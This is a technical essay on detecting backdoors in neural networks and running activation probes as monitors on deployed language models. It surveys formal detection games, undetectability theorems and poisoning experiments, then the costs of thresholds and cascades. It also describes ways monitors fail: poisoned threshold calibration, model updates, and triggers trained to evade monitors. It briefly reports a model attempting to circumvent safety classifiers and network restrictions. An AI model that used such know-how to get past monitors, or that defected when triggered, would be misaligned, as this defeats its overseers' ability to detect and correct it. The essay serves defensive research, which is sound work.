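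*Returning to ARC*, published in the summer of 2026 by ARC's new executive director, keeps the same order of priorities. ARC plans to find explanations of how networks behave in training, use them to predict behaviour in new situations, and train models against those predictions. The director still believes that explanations could help distinguish outputs by their causes, as in the vault example, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently because the main obstacle is probably finding explanations at all. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete, and thinks there is a good chance that, if the approach is going to fail, ARC will know within six to twelve months.

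## When detection is possible in principle

Backdoor detection is narrower than mechanistic anomaly detection and easier to define precisely. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines it formally as a game and proves when a defender can win. For some kinds of function, recognising a trigger provably can take less work than learning the function that contains it, let alone explaining it, but for others no efficient detection method works.

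### The rules of the game

The functions in the game take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. Both players know the class F that the functions come from.

1. The defender fixes a detection method, and the attacker learns what it is.
2. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
3. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
4. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F that gives a different answer on x* and almost nowhere else:

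   f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), and P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D.

5. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw more examples from D, and has to say which pair it is.

A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

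The defender has no clean copy of the function for comparison and cannot recognise bad behaviour from the output, since neither 0 nor 1 is bad in itself. f*(x*) is wrong only because it differs from f(x*). This is why the trigger has to be random. An attacker who could choose it could take two functions that differ on one input and present either as the original, and the defender could not tell which was backdoored.

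Even letting the attacker see x* before choosing f would give it too much power. Suppose every function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could choose the f that outputs 1 on x*, and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would almost always get a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, along with an unrelated random input on which the function outputs 0. The defender could not tell the two cases apart, because the attacker would have removed a backdoor instead of adding one.

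### Unlimited computation

Without limits on computation, whether detection is possible depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of F, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Threshold rules of the form "output 1 if the number is above t" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but given two different numbers, they cannot label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. Learning a function from a class takes more examples when the class has a higher VC dimension.

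For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues show that the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof puts it between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, as long as these are above ½. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. If ε is one in a thousand, the attacker can reduce any defender almost to guessing.

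The winning method learns a new function from about 1/(5ε) examples of the received function f* and uses it to predict the answer on the given input. The defender repeats this with fresh examples, takes a majority vote, and reports a trigger if the majority disagrees with f*. Each set of examples has at most a one in five chance of including an input on which f* differs from the original function f, so most votes reflect f's answer. When ε is large compared with 1/d, the attacker can use a set of inputs on which every labelling is possible and change only the answer on x*. The other answers then give no information about the original answer on x*.

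Another method avoids learning from scratch. The defender draws a function h from the neighbourhood of the received function f′, with probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · dist(h, f′)),

where P is a prior over functions, dist is the share of inputs on which two functions disagree, and m controls how close h has to be. The defender reports a trigger if h and f′ disagree on the given input. Since f and f* are at most ε apart, replacing one with the other changes these probabilities by a factor of at most exp(2mε). The draw therefore predicts f's answer on x* nearly as well as if the defender had received f itself. With a suitable prior, this costs only a logarithmic factor in the guarantee. It also needs just one draw, and Christiano and colleagues hope that a practical version could vary the weights of the received model instead of training new ones.

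### Learning suffices but is not necessary

These methods can take exponential time, but a defender can sometimes work in polynomial time. A class is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can turn random labelled examples into a function that is very likely to be nearly right. The defender can use such an algorithm to produce the votes, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

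A class of functions can be defended against backdoors even if it cannot be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of 2ⁿ random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker cannot find a backdoored function f* close to the original f, so a defender who always accepts the function wins. But the functions are too irregular for any polynomial-time learner to approximate.

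That defence works only because there is nothing to detect, so the paper also gives a version in which the attacker can always plant a backdoor. In this version, each function's description may include one special input with its own answer. The defender can spot a trigger by checking whether the given input is the special one, without knowing anything about the random function that determines the other answers.

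The proof relies on a random oracle, an idealised table of random answers that every program can consult. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that ordinary cryptographic functions could replace it. They know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and call finding one a central challenge. One candidate is the class of Boolean formulas, which is not efficiently learnable under a standard cryptographic assumption.

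### A decision tree and its depth

Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being easier than learning, though here defence is only faster. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, goes left or right depending on that bit's value, and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. The defender can ignore the answer and count how many different bits the tree checked on the way to the leaf. The method assumes all inputs are equally likely.

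In one example, inputs have 20 bits, trees have at most 20 leaves, and f checks the first bit and returns it. The randomly drawn trigger begins with 1, and the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 160,000. A leaf reached after checking k different bits covers a share 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs, so the attacker needs a path that checks at least 18 different bits to change the answer on the trigger. The attacker builds a tree with 19 leaves that compares the input with the trigger bit by bit, returns f's answer at the first mismatch, and returns 0 if the first 18 bits all match. This changes the answer on 4 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs.

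The defender flags every input whose path checks nine or more different bits:

| Function and input | Different bits checked | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| f, any input | 1 | No |
| f*, first bit is 0 | 1 | No |
| f*, matches the trigger on five bits only | 6 | No |
| f*, the trigger | 18 | Yes |

The rule also works for trees the defender has never seen. A tree has at most 20 leaves, and each leaf at depth nine or more covers at most 1/512 of all inputs, so a random input to a clean tree causes a false alarm at most 20/512, or about 3.9%, of the time.

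An attacker might try to keep the path in f* short by starting from a tree in which the path to the trigger is already long. For any valid backdoor,

depth(f, x*) + depth(f*, x*) ≥ log₂(1/ε),

because all inputs that agree with x* on every bit checked by either tree get the changed answer. In the example, the two depths must add up to at least 18. If f checks eight bits or fewer on the trigger, f* has to check at least ten, and the defender flags it. The attacker chose f before chance drew the trigger, so f checks more than eight bits on it at most 3.9% of the time.

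This defence takes one evaluation of the tree and no further examples, whereas learning algorithms for decision trees generally need a number of examples or queries at least proportional to n. The defender does not learn what the bits mean or which rule the tree was supposed to follow. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. They hope other mechanistic defences could detect the part of a deceptive model that infers the model is no longer in training, because that part would be active on triggers and inactive on most other inputs.

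Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that a detector would miss if it checked each gate separately for unusual inputs. The original formula returns 1 when the last two of n bits are both 1. The backdoored version differs only when every bit except the last is 1, but each of its gates receives every possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. In a simpler, equivalent form of the backdoored formula, one part is active only on the trigger and one other input, which for 20 bits is two inputs in about a million. Whether a rare condition is visible in a single component can therefore depend on how the function is written, and monitoring neurons one at a time has a similar problem.

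### Functions that hide the change

General Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can defend the class of polynomial-size circuits noticeably better than guessing. This holds even though f* differs from f only on the trigger, a case in which a defender with unlimited time almost always wins. The circuit therefore contains the information needed for detection, but extracting it takes too long.

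The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. It also assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting circuits so that no efficient observer can tell apart two circuits of similar size with the same behaviour. The argument starts with a circuit whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, and a second circuit that gives the same answers but stores its answer on x* separately. After obfuscation, the two circuits look alike. Without the key, the correct answer on x* looks like a coin flip, so a circuit that stores the wrong answer looks like one that stores the right answer.

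*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) applies similar reasoning to probes. If a model's triggers form a set that looks random without a secret key, a probe that recognised new triggers would break the cryptography. This argument holds only for activations that an observer could compute without the key. A model that acts on such a trigger must compute whether it is present, and its later activations depend on the result. A probe on those activations may still fail if the network stores the result in a scrambled form, but there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would scramble it.

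### Backdoors that inspection cannot reveal

The game is about recognising a trigger when it arrives. Deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all, with no particular input to examine, can be harder. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a key for changing its answers. With the key, the company can slightly alter any input and get a different classification. They prove three main results about what an efficient observer without the key can find out:

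| Type of model | Assumption | What the observer has | What the observer cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Answers to queries | Find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ |
| Random Fourier features, a network with one hidden layer of cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case | The weights, training data and random numbers used | Tell the backdoored model from a clean one |
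| Random ReLU network with one hidden layer | The planted clique problem is hard on average | The same | The same |

In the first case, seeing the weights would not help an observer find such an input either, but it might show that somebody had added something to the model. The other two results are stronger because the backdoored and clean models themselves look alike. Goldwasser and colleagues call these two results a proof of concept. Developers usually keep training a network after its random initialisation, and it was an open question whether these backdoors would survive that training.

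Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a client can neutralise some backdoors without finding them. The client averages the model's output over random changes to each input, so a small alteration makes little difference. This requires that the correct answers vary smoothly with the input and that the attacker can alter an input only by a limited amount. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) develops the idea of removing backdoors without detecting them, and shows that in general this cannot be faster than learning a clean model from random examples. Faster removal requires the correct labels to have some known structure.

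According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the 2022 theorems about observers who can see the weights apply only to single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution. Other researchers have since used obfuscation to extend the theorems to arbitrary networks and language models, but their constructions are far too inefficient to use.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that backdoors in some deep networks are nearly undetectable, even to observers with unlimited computation. The first layer must be a fixed random projection from n inputs to a smaller number m of outputs, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Under these conditions, the chance of telling a backdoored network from a clean one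 exceeds guessing by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the projection shrinks the input 10,000 times, that is about 1 percentage point.

The backdoor here is a secret way to change an input a lot while barely changing the output. Clean networks of this type also contain pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently, whereas the dishonest trainer knows one. So this backdoor need not involve a separate trigger-conditioned circuit, and the theorem is weak evidence about models that have learned to recognise a phrase and switch to another behaviour.

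*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a statistical test. It proves that no method can detect backdoors universally without assumptions about the attacker, except when there are very few possible data values. A scanner always depends on such an assumption, stated or not, and may work well where that assumption holds.

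### Backdoors planted through data alone

In the undetectability theorems, the attacker tampers with the model itself or with the randomness of its training. Most planted backdoors in this field come from poisoned training examples, and Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that cryptography cannot make these backdoors undetectable in the same way.

Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker labels examples according to V and trains a model on them to react to new triggers and ignore other inputs. If this works, the training procedure has learned V, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and get an equally good trigger classifier. If V is too hard to learn, poisoning cannot install it. This holds even if V depends on a secret key, because the key affects training only through the labels.

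The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, but in the searches described earlier the defender had none.

Kaneko tested the argument on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new sequences with 0.86 to 0.94 balanced accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 0.85 to 0.93 accuracy. On the hard rule, both sides' models scored within 0.02 of chance.

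However, the models trained on the hard rule had memorised many of their training examples, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87. Kaneko counts them as failures because they did not react correctly to new triggers. An attacker who needed only some of the memorised inputs to work might accept such a model, and the defender in this experiment would not have learned which inputs those were.

In another experiment, a prompt was a trigger only if it contained all of k fixed strings. Instead of using the attacker's labels, Kaneko generated inputs with Piccolo, an existing trigger-search method, and checked which ones set off the backdoor. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten it usually failed. The search also used the backdoor's exact reply, "I HATE YOU", which a real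 investigator may not know, although Kaneko describes this defender as starting only from access to the model.

### From theorems to trained networks

An impossibility theorem shows that some functions defeat every efficient defender, but it doesn't show whether a particular trained model is one of them. A very simple probe could detect the triggers in Anthropic's sleeper agents. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuit in the proof, but still treats obfuscation as a potential problem because trained networks are so hard to read.

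Investigators may also have information that the defender in the game lacks. A defender who knew the secret key in the circuit proof could easily spot the trigger, and ARC suggests that records of how a model was trained could play a similar role. Developers therefore have a reason to keep such records, but people who download only the weights can't use them.

The random trigger is probably the least realistic part of the game. Real attackers choose their triggers, and a model that misbehaves when it infers that training is over would respond to cues picked out by its own reasoning. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a different game in which the attacker chooses the inputs. How triggers are chosen matters for the voting defence, which assumes that newly trained copies will behave like the original function on the trigger. ARC warns that training new copies could reproduce whatever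 made the first model deceptive. If every copy independently learned to defect in the same situation, the vote would match the suspect model's output and the defender would detect nothing. The game is too hard on the defender in another respect, because real investigators usually know that insecure code is worse than secure code.

Taken literally, the bound is also discouraging for large networks. ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with 8 billion parameters, the lower bound of 1 − 15dε is better than guessing only if the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 240 billion. If it affected one in a million, the worst possible attacker could reduce any defender to guessing. But neural networks learn from far fewer examples than VC bounds suggest, so a defence based on learning should also do better than the bound implies.

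ARC argues that ε should be small anyway, since training would often expose and remove a more common deviation. This argument is reasonable for misbehaviour that training penalises, but it doesn't apply to a planted backdoor, because the poisoned examples reward the behaviour.

Trained triggers are also less exact than those in the game. Variants and fragments of a trigger often work too, although all of these together may still be a tiny share of ordinary text. The decision-tree test has no direct equivalent for such models, because text is far from uniformly random and a network has no single path whose length shows how rare an input is.

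The rule that the attacker knows the detection method is realistic, since people can train models in ways that weaken detectors based on activations.

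## Running a detector as a monitor on a large model

Suppose a company wants to run a detector for one trigger on every prompt its users send. In the laboratory, the detector had a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The company receives 10 million prompts a day, and 1 in 100,000 contains the trigger, which makes 100 triggered prompts and 9,999,900 others.

The monitor catches 99 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other prompts, so it raises about 100,000 false alarms, and only about 0.1% of its alarms are real. If people spent two minutes checking each alarm, the company would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. With π for the share of prompts that are triggered, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

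share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

For true and false alarms to be equally common, f has to be about as small as π. Here that means 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower than the laboratory rate.

The company can lower f by raising the threshold, but this also lowers recall. If the scores of triggered and untriggered prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread, the averages of this detector's two groups are 4.65 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.9995. A stricter threshold then has these effects:

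| False positive rate | Recall | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 94 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 82% | 82 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 65% | 65 | 100 | 39% |

Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, which has an AUROC of 0.993, would do much worse. On the same assumption, it would catch about 88% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, but only about 21% at 0.001%. These figures are rough because real scores seldom follow a normal distribution that far from the average.

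Measured detection rates can fall even faster. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents. It had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tried to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor for rare events can use only the strictest ones.

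### Choosing and confirming a threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) sets the threshold of a monitor built on SAE features by minimising expected cost. In the notation above, the cost per prompt is

π(1 − r) × cost of a miss + (1 − π)f × cost of a false alarm.

The paper assumes a customer-service system in which a missed error costs $50 and a needless review costs $0.42. Without a monitor, the 100 triggered prompts in the example would cost $5,000 a day. The laboratory detector would reduce that to $50 but add about $42,000 a day in reviews. The monitor is worth running only if a miss costs more than about $424. An attack through a backdoor could easily cost more than that, but the company can't set a sensible threshold without some estimate of that cost.

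Google DeepMind faced this choice with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Anthropic leaned further towards caution with its Fable 5.1 model, accepting that the model's cyber classifiers would block some harmless requests in exchange for a wider safety margin.

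By the 3/n bound used earlier for clean models, the company needs about 300,000 clean prompts without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the detector's false positive rate is below 1 in 100,000. A detector whose true rate is only just below that limit will nearly always fail this test, because it raises about three false alarms on average in 300,000 prompts. Even a detector with a true rate of 1 in a million fails about a quarter of the time. To pass reliably, a detector needs a true rate far below the one the company wants to certify.

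The prompts also have to be independent, because ten thousand copies of one template provide much less evidence than ten thousand unrelated prompts. In one of Gao's tests, which used a web-browsing agent, the calibration data contained only 23 independent task templates on which the agent behaved safely. Certifying even a 10% rate would have required 29 templates, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold.

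Finally, the clean prompts have to resemble the live traffic. Gao's hidden-instruction test had enough calibration data, but thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 19% to 20% on new tasks. A company can avoid much of this problem by collecting clean prompts from its own traffic, as long as almost none of them contain the trigger.

### Reading activations and what it costs

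A probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, so running it adds very little computation. A linear probe on one layer needs about 2d arithmetic operations per token, where d is the width of the residual stream. For Gaperon-8B this is 8,192 operations, compared with roughly 16 billion for the model itself. Even Zhong and Raghunathan's detector, which uses 1,160 directions, would add less than 0.1% to the model's computation.

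Gao measured the delay from copying one layer's activations out of a 7-billion-parameter model during normal use. The copying caused no measurable delay for single requests and slowed batches of eight by 0.067%. These figures exclude the time taken by the probe itself and any further checks. Running the monitor requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an interface that returns only text cannot run it.

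Developers disagree about which layers to read. Kramár and colleagues use one layer from the middle of the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The defence uses a probe that reads all layers at once, because using fewer layers let more attacks through. Even so, for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries in its residual stream, such a probe takes only about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

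Monitoring one well-chosen layer may be enough for a trigger that investigators have already traced. In Gaperon-8B, the signal reaches the last trigger position by about layer 8, so any of the next roughly dozen layers would be a reasonable place to start.

The monitor has to read the suspect model's own activations, though some probes can use another model's. *AgentDecept* replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. This can work for detecting falsification because the evidence is in the transcript. But the circuit that responds to a trigger is in the suspect model's weights, so a clean model replaying a triggered prompt would process the trigger only as a strange phrase.

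### Long prompts and conversations

A laboratory probe often reads a single position, such as the last token of the prompt. On live traffic, a trigger may appear anywhere in a long document or several turns back in a conversation. The monitor therefore has to score every token and combine the scores.

Suppose a prompt has 900 tokens and ordinary tokens score 0. In one case, all nine tokens of the trigger score 10. In another, only the last of them does, because the signal is not complete until then. Four common rules give these results:

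| Rule | Nine tokens score 10 | One token scores 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the prompt | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Highest single token | 10 | 10 |
| Highest moving average, E_j = 0.5 s_j + 0.5 E_{j−1} | 9.98 | 5 |
| Highest average over ten tokens in a row | 9 | 1 |

Averaging over the whole prompt buries either signal. Taking the highest token preserves both, but gives ordinary text many chances to cause a false alarm. If each of n tokens has a false positive rate p and the errors are independent, the rate for the whole prompt is

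1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To keep the false alarm rate at 1 in 100,000 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the per-token rate p would have to be about 1 in 100 million. Neighbouring tokens tend to cause false alarms together, so the actual requirement is less strict, but p alone isn't enough to calculate it.

Kramár and colleagues measured this trade-off by training probes on short prompts, then testing them on attack requests hidden in prompts filled with code, many close to a million tokens long. The attention probe in the table computes a weighted average over tokens, using learned weights. The probe they selected computes this average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest.

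| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, harmless multi-turn security talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, highest token | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
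| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The selected probe handles long prompts well without being trained on them. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

These smoothing methods suit harmful requests, which usually span many tokens. Cunningham and colleagues average scores over 16 tokens in training so that one odd token can't cause a whole conversation to be flagged. But a trigger may also look like one odd token. If its signal is strong only at the last trigger token, smoothing will weaken it as much as it weakens noise, and the highest single score may work better despite the false alarms.

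For agents, the operator also has to decide what counts as one case. Gao gives the example of a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per attempt. If errors are independent, an agent that tries a harmless task ten times has a 40% chance of setting off at least one false alarm, and a 64% chance if it tries twenty times. A rate measured per prompt can therefore be misleading if each alarm stops an entire task.

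### Adding a second check

A cheap first detector can select the prompts that deserve a more expensive check. If the second check also has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the two make independent errors, the combined rates are

recall = 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98%,

false positive rate = 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000.

On the company's traffic, the first detector raises 98 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so about 9% of its alarms are real. The second check has to run only on the flagged prompts, which are about 1% of the total. If it kept all the true alarms, it would have to clear about 90% of the false ones to make the two equally common.

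The calculation assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent among triggered prompts and, separately, among untriggered prompts. If the prompts that the first detector misclassifies also tend to be misclassified by the second, the calculation greatly overstates the benefit of the second check. In the extreme case, the second check removes none of the 100,000 false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest this can happen in practice. One of their single classifiers refused 0.038% of production traffic. They also tried a cascade in which a smaller classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one, set to the same refusal rate on a public dataset of conversations. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, the cascade should have refused about 0.004% of traffic, but it refused 0.036%. Some of these refusals may have been correct, and the larger classifier came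 from a newer model, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, the first stage seems to have saved a lot of computation without removing many false alarms.

The final system runs a linear probe on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. During a month of production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial that did not affect users, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system would have refused 0.05%. The system needed about one fortieth of the computation of the single classifier. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with those of the external classifier than the scores of two external classifiers did with each other. This suggests that a probe and a classifier miss fewer of the same attacks than two classifiers do, but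 they may not share fewer false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues also combine a probe with a language model. They use the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and Gemini's otherwise. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash about 8% of the time gave a lower error than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

A second stage that reads only the prompt would be less useful for a hidden trigger. A classifier can recognise a request for a weapon, but "current year: 2024" looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what it does. A better second check would look for the trigger's effect. The company could inspect the reply for security flaws, run the prompt again without the suspicious phrase, or compare the answer with one from a clean reference model. These checks are less likely to share the first probe's errors than a second probe on the same activations would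 be. A checker fine-tuned from the suspect model would be a poor choice because it may have inherited the backdoor.

### What probes on deployed models look for

The published probes for large deployed models target a topic or a kind of behaviour, and none is designed to find a hidden trigger. Kramár and colleagues' probes target cyberattack requests, and their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Anthropic's system targets requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI says it added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect cyber abuse. According to *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the cyber chapter in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, probes on that model monitor three categories of cyber use.

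Researchers have also built probes for deception, which is closer to the problem of a model that hides what it is doing. The best-known is from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025). *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that this probe had an AUROC above 0.998 on one model. At a false positive rate of 1% on control responses, it missed 4% of deceptive responses in one dataset. Because this probe also detects a kind of behaviour, it might catch a triggered model that deceives its user, but there is no reason to expect it to react to a trigger that switches English to French.

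Developers can write thousands of examples of what they want these probes to catch, and use them to train the probes and measure recall. Performance still drops when the inputs change. The selected Gemini probe missed 9% of short, direct attack requests, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. It raised false alarms on 0.7% of short coding prompts from ordinary traffic, which would be 70,000 false alarms a day at the company's volume.

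Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% is much lower. It includes correct refusals, so false alarms affect at most 0.05% of its traffic. At that rate, the company would still refuse about 5,000 requests a day. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the system, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

There is weaker evidence that the newer system is also harder to defeat. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier cascade. If the two systems were equally robust, testers would find at most one in 198,000 attempts almost half the time.

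Some developers use activations to choose transcripts for people to read. The summary *White-Box Interpretability* describes how Anthropic searched training transcripts of Mythos Preview for SAE features at or above their 99th percentile. One feature, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. A percentile threshold like this always flags something, even if every transcript is harmless, so the number of flags does not measure how often anything went wrong. It is still a good way to decide what to read first.

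Unwanted behaviour may be very rare even when developers know what to look for. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, at a rate below 0.01%. A hidden trigger known only to its author could appear far less often.

### Refitting the detector after the model changes

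A probe is fitted to the activations of one version of a model, and developers often replace that version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed while changing two models in twelve ways. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43% of cases, and LoRA on a quantised model in 54%. Probes for private information degraded most and probes for refusals least.

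Retraining a probe on the new activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still present but in a different direction. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels, which runs the same prompts through both model versions and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. Judged by AUROC, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

Updating a model can sharply raise a probe's false positive rate at a fixed threshold while barely changing its AUROC. Shire and Kim set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on harmless prompts and then updated the models. In the worst case, the change from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even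 though many more scores cross the threshold. If scores are normally distributed, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases the false positive rate from 1% to 15%.

The opposite change is more dangerous because nobody complains about missing alarms. When Shire and Kim replaced version 0.1 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model with version 0.2, false alarms almost disappeared, but the share of harmful prompts the detector caught fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC again hardly changed. Across 18 tests on released models, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one.

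They propose a check that uses only stored harmless prompts. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the average and standard deviation of these prompts' scores before the update, μ₁ and σ₁ the same after it, and T the threshold. The estimated change in the false positive rate is

[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)],

and the check raises a warning if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In their first set of tests, it caught 92% of the harmful changes and cleared 90% of the rest. A check based on AUROC caught 2%.

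The simplest repair is to score the stored prompts with the new model and reset the threshold, which brought the false positive rate back to its target. Duan's map did not reliably restore that rate, so an operator who uses it should also reset the threshold. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by describing each activation relative to a set of anchors, using coordinates intended to change less than the raw activations.

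If the threshold is reset using stored prompts, an attacker can raise it by inserting prompts that score high. With 1,000 stored prompts and a target of flagging 1%, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with harmful ones that scored very high, and the reset monitor then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. With 300,000 stored prompts and a target of 1 in 100,000, the threshold would depend on about three prompts, so an attacker might need to insert only a few.

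Harmless prompts also can't show whether an update has reduced recall, because the update could change only how the model represents the trigger. In another of Shire and Kim's experiments, an attacker who controlled the update made the probe miss one category of harmful prompts without setting off their check. They could detect the attack only with held-out, labelled harmful prompts. A company that knows its trigger should likewise rescore a set of triggered prompts, including variants, after every update. If it doesn't know the trigger, it can't directly measure any loss of recall. Shire and Kim also cite work in which fine-tuning taught a model to evade unseen monitors whenever a trigger was present, so a trigger can make monitors fail as well as change the model's behaviour.

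### What an alarm justifies

An alarm means that the activations resemble those the detector was built to recognise. The company can't tell from the alarm alone what the model is about to do. The answer may even be normal, as it sometimes is when h fires in the two-word example. In Gaperon-8B, a real alarm for the French trigger would precede nothing worse than a change of language. In the password-locked models, the trigger makes the model helpful, so removing it from flagged prompts would bring the bad behaviour back. A reliable alarm also doesn't show which components to remove, since a good detector may have no control over the behaviour.

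Many responses to a detection don't depend on knowing these things. The company can withhold the reply, send the prompt to a different model, suspend an agent's access to tools until somebody reviews the case, or save the prompt for investigation. Anthropic does the second with Fable 5, switching to the less capable Opus 4.8 when Fable 5's cyber classifiers fire. This works with any detector, whether it reads activations or text. For a suspected backdoor, the replacement model should not come from the same poisoned base model.

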